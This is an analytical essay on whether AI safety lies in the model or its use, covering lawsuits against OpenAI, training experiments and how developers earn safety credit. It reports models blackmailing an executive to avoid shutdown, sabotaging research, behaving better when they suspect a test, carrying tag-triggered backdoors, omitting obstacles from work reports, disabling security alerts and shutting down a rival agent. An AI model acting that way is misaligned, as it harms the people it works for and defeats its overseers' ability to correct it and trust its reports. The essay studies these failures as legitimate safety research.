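The main issue in a case about the 2025 shooting at Florida State University is what OpenAI could have known. The widow of one of the victims alleges that ChatGPT either failed to "connect the dots" in its conversations with the accused man or was never properly designed to recognise the threat. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the suit. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it couldn't have known what he was planning and had no duty to warn anyone. This legal defence makes the same point about missing information as Narayanan and Kapoor. Its strength depends on the facts, and a court would need to look at what he typed.

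The same disposition in a model can raise separate questions for different victims. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself in August 2025, and two suits allege that ChatGPT had encouraged his delusions. OpenAI asked a federal judge to dismiss the suit brought on behalf of his estate because his mother's estate was already suing in state court. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that the judge refused in April 2026. He reasoned that whether the model encourages delusions in a way that led to her death isn't necessarily the same question as whether it encourages them in a way that led to his. A finding that the model encourages delusions would be important, but it wouldn't settle either case.

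Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the October suits mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents, about a harmful product. The states' evidence includes the age rating of 12 or 13 and over that OpenAI claimed for its app. The states also allege that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe although its design put children and other vulnerable people in serious danger (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*).

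Narayanan and Kapoor worried that companies would certify their models as safe and then avoid liability for what users did. The states' argument shows how a safety claim can instead make a company more liable. A company that tells parents its product is safe for a 13-year-old has made a promise about users of that age, so it can hardly object when one of them uses the product as 13-year-olds typically do.

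Most of these claims concern people who talked to a finished product. But the states also warn of "rogue" agents that commit computer crimes or act against their users' intentions, and they cite OpenAI's admissions about an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Iowa has added a separate claim about how OpenAI tests its autonomous agents. This claim is the closest to Korzekwa's worry, because when an agent does damage during a test, there is no customer who could have misused it.

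## Does good conduct carry over from one use to another?

Researchers can study whether an AI that behaves well in one use also behaves well in others. If friendliness is a property of the AI, it should still behave well when its use changes. If friendliness is a property of the use, the same model should behave differently from one use to another. If it depends on both, some models should behave well in more uses than others, but the use should still affect how they behave.

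Different actions don't always mean different conduct, as with Yudkowsky's Friendly traffic controller. For good conduct to carry over, the AI has to meet the same standard in each use, such as telling its user the truth whether she wants a poem or a tax return.

The first view can be tested if it means that a model's conduct in one setting predicts its conduct in another. If it meant only that a model's behaviour is a fixed property of the model, no experiment could refute it, because any pattern of behaviour, however erratic, is in a sense a fixed property. "Polite in conversation but treacherous when threatened" can describe a model, just as "dissolves in water but not in oil" describes salt.

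Nearly all the experiments so far test what an AI does itself, not what people do with its output. So they can't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about phishing, since a model could write every email in good faith and still help a criminal.

### Blackmail that nobody asked for

In 2025 Aengus Lynch, Benjamin Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study of 16 models from several companies. Each model worked as an assistant in a fictional firm and could read the company's email and send messages without approval. In one scenario the assistant had the goal of serving American interests. It learned from the emails that an executive called Kyle was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Nobody suggested blackmail, but Claude Opus 4 blackmailed Kyle in 96% of the runs.

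The scenario has no bad user, which is a problem for the view that safety lies in use. But the model's goal of serving American interests came from the system prompt, the standing instructions that a deployer gives a model. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) quotes typical reasoning from a model that chose blackmail. The model calls the plan an "ethical gray area" and goes ahead because it can't serve American interests if it is shut down. So the deployer supplied the final goal, and the model worked out for itself that it had to survive and that blackmail was a way to do so.

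Lynch and colleagues also tried removing the motives for blackmail. Some models still used it when they were threatened with replacement but the company's plans didn't conflict with their goal. Blackmail almost disappeared when there was neither a goal conflict nor a threat of replacement.

The same model therefore behaved very differently depending on the setting. This supports the second view less than it seems to, because the emails only gave the model a motive and an opportunity. We still call a shop assistant who empties the till dishonest, even if the till was left unlocked.

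Comparing models in the same scenarios shows how much the model matters. Kutasov and colleagues used three "honeypots", tests that tempt a model to blackmail someone, sabotage research, or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs on average. Claude Opus 4.5, a later model, scored 0% on Anthropic's tests of this kind. The scenarios hadn't become less tempting, so the difference must come from the models, though it might be a difference in how they respond to tests.

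The explanation Kutasov and colleagues favour for the earlier failures is that the Claude 4 models' good conduct in chat didn't carry over to office work. Nearly all of Anthropic's training in good behaviour for these models consisted of ordinary chat. That had been enough while people mostly used the models for chatting, but it wasn't enough once a model could send emails and run programs by itself.

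In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, though it still misbehaved quite often when the name was Claude. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the model treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and reverts to what it learned before its safety training, from data that included a lot of science fiction about treacherous AIs. If so, the good conduct belongs less to the model than to a character called Claude, which the model plays more reliably in some settings than in others. Yudkowsky's definitions assume that an AI has one set of goals, and this result suggests that the assumption may not hold for a language model.

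### Two ways to train the same model

Kutasov and colleagues then compared two kinds of training to correct Claude Sonnet 4. The obvious one was to train it on the test or something very like it. For this, they had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, and kept the examples in which the AI resisted. The other was to train it on conversations in which a *user* faces the dilemma and the AI gives careful advice. In these conversations, the AI uses no tools, receives no threats, and has nothing to gain.

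The amounts below are in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| What the training examples showed | Amount | Misbehaviour on the three honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | none | 22% |
| An AI resisting temptation in test-like scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, but with more reasoning about ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same again, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
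| An AI advising a user about a dilemma | 3 million | 1% or less |

The examples in the second row hardly helped, which is surprising because every one showed an AI doing the right thing in a situation much like the test. Examples in which the AI also explained why it was doing the right thing helped far more. The researchers got these by telling the model to be open and to respect human decisions while it wrote them, then deleted that instruction before training.

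Training on the advice conversations worked as well as the best of the test-like training, with about a twenty-eighth of the material. Claude had rewritten each answer in these conversations, as a last step, to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, misbehaviour rose to 19%, hardly better than with no extra training, so it wasn't enough for the conversations to be about ethics.

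Claude Sonnet 4 wrote this material, so it could explain quite well, when asked, why one shouldn't give in to temptation, even though it gave in during about a fifth of the runs. This is the gap between understanding a goal and having it that Yudkowsky had pointed out to Hibbard. At least on these tests, the gap was easier to close than he might have expected, since the model improved after training on its own advice.

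The better evidence on whether good conduct carries over comes from a separate audit covering many other kinds of misconduct. The model trained on advice did best on the audit's overall measure of misbehaviour. Training on test-like scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour there, even with 85 million tokens, although the two versions of the model had done about equally well on the honeypots.

This result counts against judging an AI by its conduct in a single setting. As in Yudkowsky's example of the two chess-playing AIs, the two versions of Sonnet 4 differed internally, and the difference appeared when the setting changed. That favours the first view, but only for the version that learned from advice, because the other had learned something closer to a rule about honeypots.

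Anthropic has seen the same thing in a released model. After it trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on test-like scenarios, the model's rate of blackmail fell almost to zero. But in situations far from its training, the model misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because the two models differ in many other ways.

### Stories, documents and unused tools

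Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and fictional stories about AIs that behave well. This material resembled the test even less than the advice did, which at least dealt with ethical dilemmas. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail, and many just described a difficult conversation with a user. Training on a large set of these documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

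That is a big improvement, but the model still blackmailed people in one run out of five, which is too often to call it friendly. Good conduct is also of little use if later training removes it, so the researchers checked whether the effect would last through reinforcement learning. They took four versions of a smaller model, three of them trained on the constitutional documents, and gave all four the same reinforcement learning for harmlessness. The benefit lasted, and the two kinds of training seemed to reinforce each other.

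The documents didn't produce a fully consistent character. The models, even Claude Opus 4.5, answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. A model can apparently describe Claude's values correctly without fully adopting them.

Another experiment shows that some of the barriers to carrying good conduct from one use to another are superficial. The researchers took ordinary training conversations in which a user makes a harmful request, varied the system prompts and added descriptions of tools. The tools were of no use for the request, and a human was present throughout. Even so, the model's conduct on the honeypots improved faster, by a small but significant amount.

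*Teaching Claude Why* proposes that advice and stories work because they teach reasons, which apply in more situations than examples of good behaviour do. That fits the results, but Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand the mechanism. They also worked mainly with small and medium-sized models from one company.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides some further support. They had AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train ten failings out of a model, including deception and flattery. The best methods also improved the model's behaviour on a benchmark that the agents hadn't used, and in longer conversations with an auditor. This is a smaller step than carrying over to a very different use, since one test of deception resembles another. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times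 as large, but that shows that the methods carry over between models, not that any one model's conduct carries over between uses.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) is more pessimistic. Jack Lindsey, who works at Anthropic on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The update summarises experience rather than reporting an experiment, so it is hard to weigh, but it comes from a team that investigates Claude's misbehaviour in practice. It needn't contradict Kutasov and colleagues, who reported the methods that worked best on a problem they had chosen. Their first attempt, with the test-like examples, is a good illustration of what Lindsey describes.

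### Bad habits that spread

Bad training can also spoil conduct in distant settings, as Jan Betley and colleagues showed in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes computer code with security holes and doesn't tell the user. When they then asked it a selected set of questions unrelated to code, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as that AIs should enslave humans.

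In one variation on the experiment, the examples contained the same faulty code, but the user had asked for it, explaining that it was for a class on computer security. The model trained on these examples didn't become broadly misaligned, so the code alone didn't cause the misalignment. The original model had probably learned something like the attitude of a person who would slip faulty code to an unsuspecting customer, and that attitude spread to other uses. As in the result with advice, the reasons for an action mattered more than the action.

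In the other variation, the assistant wrote faulty code only when the user's message began with a particular tag. The resulting model seemed well behaved without the tag, and a buyer who tested it without knowing the tag would have called it friendly. When somebody used the tag, the model gave misaligned answers on many subjects. Both sides can cite this result, because the misalignment was broad, as one would expect of a trait, but a single tag in the user's message could turn it on and off.

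Later work has found the same kind of spread from other training data. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which the data consisted of individually harmless biographical facts. A developer can therefore give a model bad dispositions even when nothing in the training data is bad on its own.

The spread is also uneven, and Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to find out why in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. They varied the learning schedule but found no strong example of a model that learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned in general. The model's internal activity as it read each test question, recorded before any narrow training, partly predicted how aligned its answers would be afterwards. The training also shifted this activity in similar ways on the training prompts and on the unrelated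 questions.

The narrow training seems to make one fairly general change inside the model, and how much of it appears in an answer depends on the question and on what the model was like before. This is good evidence that the change is in the model, but it gives little support to the idea that friendliness is a single quantity a tester could measure with a handful of questions, since even after the narrow training Betley's model answered acceptably about four times out of five.

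### The same model with different instructions

All of these experiments changed the model, but changing what surrounds it can also work, as OpenAI found with GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, two models it released in November 2026. On most alignment tests they did about as well as their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. But OpenAI's safety report on the models, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), says they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work, according to the extracts in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The system card covers this fault in a section titled "Blocker Deception". For example, if a user asks for the year's total sales and the file for March is missing, a model with this fault might add up the other eleven months and present the result as the total.

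OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the company substantially reduced the omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its programming product. The model was the same with and without the instructions, so how candid GPT-6.2 Astra is about obstacles depends on the product it is in. A company that builds its own product on the model may have to write its own instructions.

Of these results, this one supports the third view most clearly, because the fault came with a new model and was remedied by an instruction in the system. But the remedy also relied on the model, since an instruction works only if the model follows it. When Lynch and colleagues added instructions against such behavior to their blackmail scenario, blackmail became less common but didn't stop. Instructions may be enough for a model that is careless about reporting obstacles but not for one that has a reason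 to disobey, so the setting may offer the least protection against the models that most need restraining.

An instruction can also cause harm. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an agent whose user told it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include automatic notifications and disabled the company's security alerts. It was apparently trying to do what the user wanted, so it was aligned in Christiano's sense. It would have done no damage if the user had not mentioned Slack.

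Developers sometimes want a model to behave differently in different settings. OpenAI, for example, planned to offer a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that would refuse fewer cybersecurity requests, but only to a small group of separately approved users. A model that explains an attack to a company's defenders but refuses to explain it to a stranger may be applying the same standard to both, so a difference in the number of refusals doesn't by itself show that good conduct failed to carry over.

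OpenAI has also done the reverse experiment, changing the model while keeping the product and the tasks the same. In a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Tests as a setting

A test is an unusual use of an AI. The most important conduct has to carry over from tests to ordinary work, but models increasingly distinguish between the two.

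In the blackmail study, Claude Opus 4 sometimes wrote down whether it thought the situation was real. It blackmailed Kyle in about 55% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in under 7% of those in which it said it was being tested. The gap doesn't prove that the belief changed its behaviour, since a model that has already decided on blackmail might be less inclined to raise the question. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a more direct experiment, in which researchers altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to suppress its awareness of being tested. Its rate of misalignment rose from 0% to about 8%. The alteration may have had other effects too, so 8% isn't necessarily how often the model would misbehave in real use, but 0% was clearly too low an estimate.

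Models can behave better in real use than in tests. OpenAI found that some models, which often reason about what a test is for, respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Its experiments suggest that this is partly because of how a model interprets the test's purpose. For instance, a model might ignore a warning it would otherwise obey if it takes the test to be measuring persistence.

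In the same study, the models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use. A test can misstate how often a model will misbehave and still show which of two models is safer. This pattern is roughly what one would expect if models differ in how well they behave and the setting also shifts the behaviour of all of them.

Later Claude models have excellent scores on the honeypots, but Kutasov and colleagues warn that a score of 0% covers only the situations they tested, and that their auditing can't rule out others in which Claude would do something catastrophic. The scores are good evidence that training has improved the models, but weaker evidence that the models have no harmful goals of their own, especially as models get better at recognising a test.

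### An experiment that would separate the views

Most of these studies changed either the model or the setting. An experiment that tested every combination of the two would better distinguish the three views. Suppose researchers put models A and B to work in both an office and a bank, and count how often each model misbehaves in each setting. Each view predicts a different pattern, as these invented figures show.

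| | A in the office | A in the bank | B in the office | B in the bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety is in the model | 2% | 2% | 20% | 20% |
| Safety is in the use | 2% | 20% | 2% | 20% |
| Safety depends on both | 2% | 2% | 2% | 20% |

In general, the rate for model *m* in setting *s* is

*y(m, s)* = *μ* + *a(m)* + *b(s)* + *c(m, s)*

where *μ* is the average, *a* is what the model adds everywhere, *b* is what the setting adds for every model, and *c* is what is peculiar to the combination. The first view expects *a* to account for most of the variation, and the second expects *b* to. In the last row of the table, no choice of *a* and *b* alone can produce the figures. If *c* were zero, A's rate in the office plus B's in the bank would equal A's in the bank plus B's in the office, but the sums are 22% and 4%. A large *c* is bad news for testers, because anyone who tried these models only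 in the office would think them equally safe.

OpenAI already has part of the method. It takes real conversations, removes identifying details, and has different models continue from the same point. When the task needs tools, another language model imitates the tools' responses, using a copy of the files and a record of what happened the first time. Researchers could replay the same conversations with different standing instructions, different permissions and another name for the AI. They would need to make the simulated tools realistic, since a model may notice odd responses.

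The choice of models and settings matters as much as the arithmetic. The most informative models would be pairs like the two versions of Claude Sonnet 4, which score the same on familiar tests but learned in different ways. Somebody other than the developer should choose the settings after training is over. Otherwise a developer could train on every setting in the experiment, and *b* and *c* would look small because of that training rather than because of good character.

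The experiment would leave out the setting that worried Yudkowsky most, in which an AI has so much power that nobody can stop it. Researchers can raise the stakes step by step and see whether conduct gets worse, but good conduct at lower stakes doesn't prove that an AI would behave well in that setting.

A fair test of the second view would measure harm as well as the AI's conduct. A company could hire testers to pose as criminals and have them use either a permissive or a cautious model to write phishing emails to staff who had agreed to take part, with the company's email scanner on for only half of the messages. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, replacing the permissive model with the cautious one would hardly change how many people open the harmful attachment, while turning on the scanner would greatly reduce that number.

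## When a developer deserves credit for safety

A developer deserves credit for safety only to the extent that a good or harmless result comes from something the developer did. Suppose a company runs the phishing experiment and hardly any of its staff open the harmful attachment. The developer may have trained the model well, the company may have bought a good scanner, or the testers may have been bad at phishing.

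### Why a checklist wasn't enough

Early writers on Friendly AI were slow to give anyone this kind of credit. In the policy chapter of *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky argued that a project could have every recommended feature and still not be safe. He wrote that researchers had often advertised programs as working like the human brain when the programs were no match for an earthworm's. He compared a law requiring Friendliness to a law requiring programmers to write modular code, meaning code in self-contained parts. Programmers who understand the idea will try to do this anyway, and the law could only make the others write code that looks modular.

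An inspector can check some safety features. Guidelines from the Foresight Institute, for instance, recommended that a self-replicating machine carry an encrypted blueprint, so that any copying error scrambles it. Yudkowsky thought an inspector could also check, with more difficulty, whether an AI treats its goals as guesses about something outside itself. But he saw no way to check whether the programmers had been rationalizing when they told the AI what was good. He concluded that no law could both guarantee a Friendly AI and be enforced objectively by a court.

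A law can improve safety without guaranteeing it. Building codes save lives even though they don't guarantee that a house will stand. Yudkowsky accepted that a review board would do some good if at least one leading project was less competent than the board, but he worried about the chaos it would cause by imposing its ideas on all the other projects. He also accepted that lists of features, test problems and performance measures could help people judge a project, as long as they could also use their own judgement.

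Yudkowsky (2003), in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, told Hibbard that guidelines couldn't replace a researcher's own understanding. He allowed that there might one day be rules simple enough for anyone to follow safely, perhaps provided after superintelligence arrives, but he couldn't write them himself. On this view, developers deserve credit if they understand why their design works. This credit is hard to award, because only someone who understands the problem can tell whether a developer does. Patients who can't judge a surgeon's understanding can look at the surgeon's record, but a developer's record doesn't help if the first serious failure kills everyone.

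In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky applied this standard to himself. In 2002 he had realised that his 1997 AI proposals, so far as they made sense at all, would have been disastrous. He wrote that he was not "being graded on a curve", because even the best available project could kill everybody. He also complained that AI researchers give people some credit for being ready to write code and look down on anyone who admits they are not.

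Whether a system is safe doesn't depend on how it compares with others, but a developer can reasonably get credit for doing better than its competitors. Similarly, a trainee pilot who comes top of a bad class with 40% has done better than the others but still shouldn't fly the plane.

It is hard to say whether giving up a dangerous plan earned Yudkowsky credit for safety. He himself thought it would be too proud to say that he had almost destroyed the world, and one commenter put the chance that he would ever build a general AI at zero. If the commenter was right, giving up the plan prevented no harm, and Yudkowsky would deserve praise for his honesty but no credit for safety.

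### Harmless because hopeless

The Institute's dealings with Goertzel raised the same problem. In 2010, contributors to LessWrong discussed why the Institute had made him director of research while he was building Novamente. Wei Dai quoted Yudkowsky's 2005 prediction that everyone would die if Novamente ever succeeded. One reply was "mostly harmless". Another, "Wholly perceived impotence", seems to have been about Hugo de Garis, a researcher who worked on artificial brains and expected a war over them.

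Someone can consistently believe that a project is mostly harmless and that it would kill everyone if it worked. For example, they might give Novamente a one in 100,000 chance of becoming superintelligent and a 99% chance of killing everyone if it did, which makes the total risk just under one in 100,000. Goertzel had tried to make Novamente Friendly, but on these invented figures his efforts would have reduced the risk by only 1%. The risk would be low mainly because the project was expected to fail. He would deserve little credit for that, and the risk would rise once the project started to go well.

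### Three reasons for a low risk

In August 2026, Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, published a report on the risks from its most advanced models, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, reviewed the part about misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They considered the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and they weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

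The reviewers did a fairly lightweight review, based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it but did neither, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives three kinds of reason for thinking the risk is low. The first is that the models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly. The second is alignment. Anthropic judges the expected harm from known misalignment to be low, and considers it "very unlikely" that a model has severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. The third is safeguards, which Anthropic expects to prevent a catastrophe from known misalignment but considers only "somewhat likely" to prevent one from pervasive, unnoticed misalignment.

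It matters which of these reasons is the main one. Let *c* be the chance that a model is able to cause a catastrophe, *m* the chance that it tries to if it is able, and *f* the chance that the safeguards then fail. The risk is *c* × *m* × *f*. Here are two hypothetical developers whose models are equally capable.

| | *m* | *f* | Risk if *c* is 1% | Risk if *c* is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 50% | 50% | 0.25% | 20% |
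| Developer B | 5% | 10% | 0.005% | 0.4% |

While *c* is 1%, both developers can truthfully call the risk low. But A's risk is low almost entirely because its model is weak, so it grows to 20% as the model improves. B's work keeps protecting people if it is just as effective on a stronger model, which is a large assumption.

Limited capability can be a safety measure. A developer that leaves texts about dangerous biology out of the training data deserves credit for the resulting limits on its model. Anthropic can claim little of this credit here. Its strategy depends on having frontier models, so it is working to remove the limits that the reviewers found reassuring.

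The report's case against unnoticed, pervasive misalignment also shows how hard it is to measure *m*. It combines four weaker claims that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", each based on different grounds, such as experience with earlier models or an assessment of the current ones. Suppose each ground cuts the odds to a third. Together they cut the odds to 1/81 if they are independent, but the right figure might be close to a third if they share a blind spot.

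A year earlier, METR (2025) had reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and warned that the model could in theory be doing a lot of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the report's evaluations wouldn't make obvious. METR considered this unlikely, partly because of experience with earlier models and partly because Opus 4's capabilities were limited. By July 2026 the models were far more capable, but their remaining limits were still the main reason for comfort.

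### Scores that rise with ability

Developers more often claim credit by pointing to good scores on safety tests. In *Safetywashing*, a 2024 study, Richard Ren and colleagues asked how much of the improvement in such scores came from general progress in AI. For each of dozens of language models, they combined results on standard tests of ability, in subjects like mathematics and general knowledge, into a single capability score. Then they calculated how closely the models' ranking by capability matched their ranking on each safety test. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings were identical, and 0 that they were unrelated.

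The correlation between a model's general capability and its score was about 0.8 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, and about the same for ETHICS, which tests its moral judgements. A developer could therefore expect better scores on both just by training a more capable model, and then advertise the result as progress in safety. Ren and colleagues called this "safetywashing". The pattern didn't hold for every test. More capable models did worse on WMDP, for example, where a model does badly if it knows things that would help someone make weapons. Ren and colleagues recommended that researchers report these correlations and work on safety measures that don't improve just because models become more capable.

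A test can be useful despite a high correlation. A doctor who learns more medicine becomes safer for her patients, and a model that repeats fewer falsehoods may be safer for its users. The improvement is real, but the developer would have got it anyway, so the study is a better argument about whether the developer deserves credit than about whether the model is safe. Its figures describe models from 2024 and earlier, and may not hold for current ones.

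Anthropic gave a related warning in November 2026. According to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, the company admitted that when it calls a model safer than the last one, it means the model did better on a set of tests somebody built. Small choices can change the results, such as whether the questions are multiple-choice and how the options are ordered. A program that answers "no" to everything, including a message from someone thinking of suicide, would get full marks on a test that counts only refusals. Anthropic recommends also counting how often a model refuses harmless requests, and testing long conversations, since a model that handles the first message well may fail by the fifth.

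### A claim that could fail

In *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe*, David Manheim (2023) raised the more basic objection that language models had no specification against which to judge their safety. Engineers might rate a metal rod for a certain load, time and temperature range, and the rod fails if it bends too far under those conditions. The same rod may pass for one application and fail for another. Manheim argued that nobody had laid down what language models must not do or where people must not use them, so a tester could look for known faults, but no result would count as failing. He concluded that a model is unsafe if its developer releases it when it has not passed a relevant standard and does not state clearly what it is safe for.

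Commenters thought this went too far. One pointed out that a rod that meets a standard would hold up a car just as well without the standard. Another observed that there is no standard for grizzly bears, yet people can talk sensibly about when a bear is safe. Manheim partly agreed and suggested a clumsier title, to the effect that nobody can *claim* a system is safe in some way without being able to say what being unsafe in that way would mean.

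The weaker version is right, and it is enough for judging whether a developer deserves credit. An untested rod may be strong, but its maker isn't justified in advertising it as strong. The example also fits the view that safety depends on both the thing and its use. Strength is a property of the rod, but an engineer can't say whether the rod is strong enough without knowing what it has to hold up.

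Some of Anthropic's recent claims meet Manheim's condition, since outsiders have been able to find fault with them. The company's February 2026 report rated the catastrophic risk from models automating AI research as "very low". METR (2026) found this claim inadequately supported, and Anthropic was to revise the report. In August, according to the Japanese outlet ITmedia (2026), Anthropic raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". In one Anthropic experiment, several AI agents had to compete in a shared workspace, and the company's model Mythos 5 shut down a rival.

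METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which Anthropic shared a good deal of private data, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic could not have faced this criticism if it had never written down a threshold. It deserves some credit for the candour that made it easy to criticise, but that candour doesn't make the models safer until somebody acts on the criticism.

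The main weakness of these standards is that Anthropic sets them. The August report updated two thresholds, for automated research and for biological and chemical weapons. Some such changes may well be improvements, but a company that can change its own standards can also weaken them. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, complains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company's new safety policy broke promises that many people had relied on in making important decisions. He reads it as a plan that Anthropic can change at any time rather than a set of commitments. If he is right, people who admired the company for its old promises gave it credit in advance for something it didn't do.

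### Grading the companies

Outsiders also grade whole companies. The best-known ratings are in the AI Safety Index, published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns about the dangers of advanced technology. In the December 2025 edition, a panel of experts gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Five other companies, including Meta, xAI and DeepSeek, got a D or slightly lower. No company got more than a D for its plans to keep control of AI that matches or exceeds human ability.

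The best company didn't get an A, so these grades aren't on a curve. As Mowshowitz remarks of Anthropic in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), a company can be the best of the alternatives and still not be good enough. The grades mostly measure what companies do, such as assessing risks, publishing information and protecting employees who report problems. A company could do all of this well and still produce a dangerous model, or do it badly and produce a harmless one. The index is therefore closer to a measure of how much credit a developer deserves than of how safe its models are. A buyer would need another source to find out whether a particular model will leak customers' data.

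Graders also have to rely on what they can see, such as the safety reports that OpenAI publishes with its major models. David Robinson, who led the writing of those reports, resigned in 2026 because he thought AI companies weren't being nearly careful enough. In a statement that Mowshowitz quotes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* (2026), Robinson argued that people need to look deeper than specific rules or new laws, and talk about culture. Mowshowitz adds that people determined to get round a rule will always manage it. Their argument is close to Yudkowsky's point about modular code. Published reports still have some use, since Mowshowitz bases much of his criticism on them.

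### Four cases

The definitions in the earlier debates give different verdicts when safety and credit come apart. Consider four AI systems:

- **The clumsy chatbot.** Its developer did no safety work. It tries to help anyone with anything, but its letters are so bad that no swindler can use them.
- **The misused model.** Its developer trained it carefully to refuse fraud. A swindler hides his purpose and gets a courteous letter from a bank.
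- **The contained model.** It secretly puts its maker's account number into letters about money. A bank that uses it has a filter that takes the number out again.
- **The lucky pharmacist.** A hospital lets an untested system order its drugs. The system confuses two drugs with similar names, but in the year that the hospital uses it, no doctor prescribes either.

The early definitions were meant for far more powerful AIs, so the table applies them loosely.

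| What the definition looks at | Clumsy chatbot | Misused model | Contained model | Lucky pharmacist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results | Passes | Fails this time | Passes | Passes |
| The AI's own conduct | Passes, barely | Fails this time | Fails | Passes so far |
| Humane values | Fails | May pass | Fails | Fails |
| Expected effect of the design | Little effect either way | Depends on its users | Bad without the filter | Fails |
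| Intent alignment | Passes | Passes, towards the swindler | Fails | Passes |
| How people use it | Safe | Unsafe | Safe at this bank | Unsafe |

The clumsy chatbot passes most of these tests, though its developer did nothing to earn that result. Only the demand for humane values clearly excludes it, because it has no values that weigh against harming people. For the same reason, Yudkowsky ruled out safety measures that depend on an AI staying stupid. If the developer doubles the size of the model and its letters improve, it will write better letters for swindlers too.

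The misused model had worse results, although its developer did far more to make it safe. Even an AI with humane values could have been tricked into writing the same letter. The developer deserves credit for every fraud the model refused to help with, but not for this one. Whether the developer deserves blame depends on how easily it could have foreseen the trick and how many honest letters a stricter model would have refused to write.

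The bank deserves the credit for keeping its customers safe from the contained model. The same model would steal from the customers of any bank without the filter, so a developer who cited this bank's clean record would be taking credit for the bank's work. If the developer had found the fault, warned its customers and supplied the filter, it would deserve most of the credit for the safety of the banks' customers, even though the model would be just as bad.

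The lucky pharmacist is trying to order the right drugs, so it counts as aligned in Christiano's sense, and its results are perfect. But anyone who understood its design would expect it to poison someone eventually, so its developer deserves no more credit than the developer of the AI that flips a coin and happens to do good, which is none. Careless programmers who arrive at a reliable design by luck deserve no credit for the design either, but if they then test the system thoroughly and release it only because it passed, they deserve credit for the testing.

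Credit requires a comparison, so no row in the table settles who deserves it. The natural comparison is between what people should have expected with the developer's safety work and without it, given what anyone could have known at the time. By that measure, the developer of the misused model deserves credit and the other three do not. Kroes and van de Poel's condition that a good effect must come about because of the design is similar, but it leaves out filters, warnings and rules, which can protect people just as well.

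### Partial work and rules for users

Developers can reasonably complain that such comparisons are hard to make when several safeguards work together. Suppose a model receives 1,000 harmful requests, and the developer's training and a deployer's filter would each stop 90% of them alone. If their failures are independent, 10 requests get through. Without either one of the safeguards, 100 would get through, so each seems to have prevented only 90. But together they prevented 990, so neither seems to get credit for the other 810.

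Economists' standard way to divide credit is the Shapley value, which averages what each contributor adds over every order in which they might have joined. Whichever safeguard comes first stops 900 requests and the second stops another 90, so each gets credit for the average, 495, and the total comes to 990. This is a convention that doesn't establish who really stopped the requests, but it avoids the conclusion that neither contributor mattered much when both did good work.

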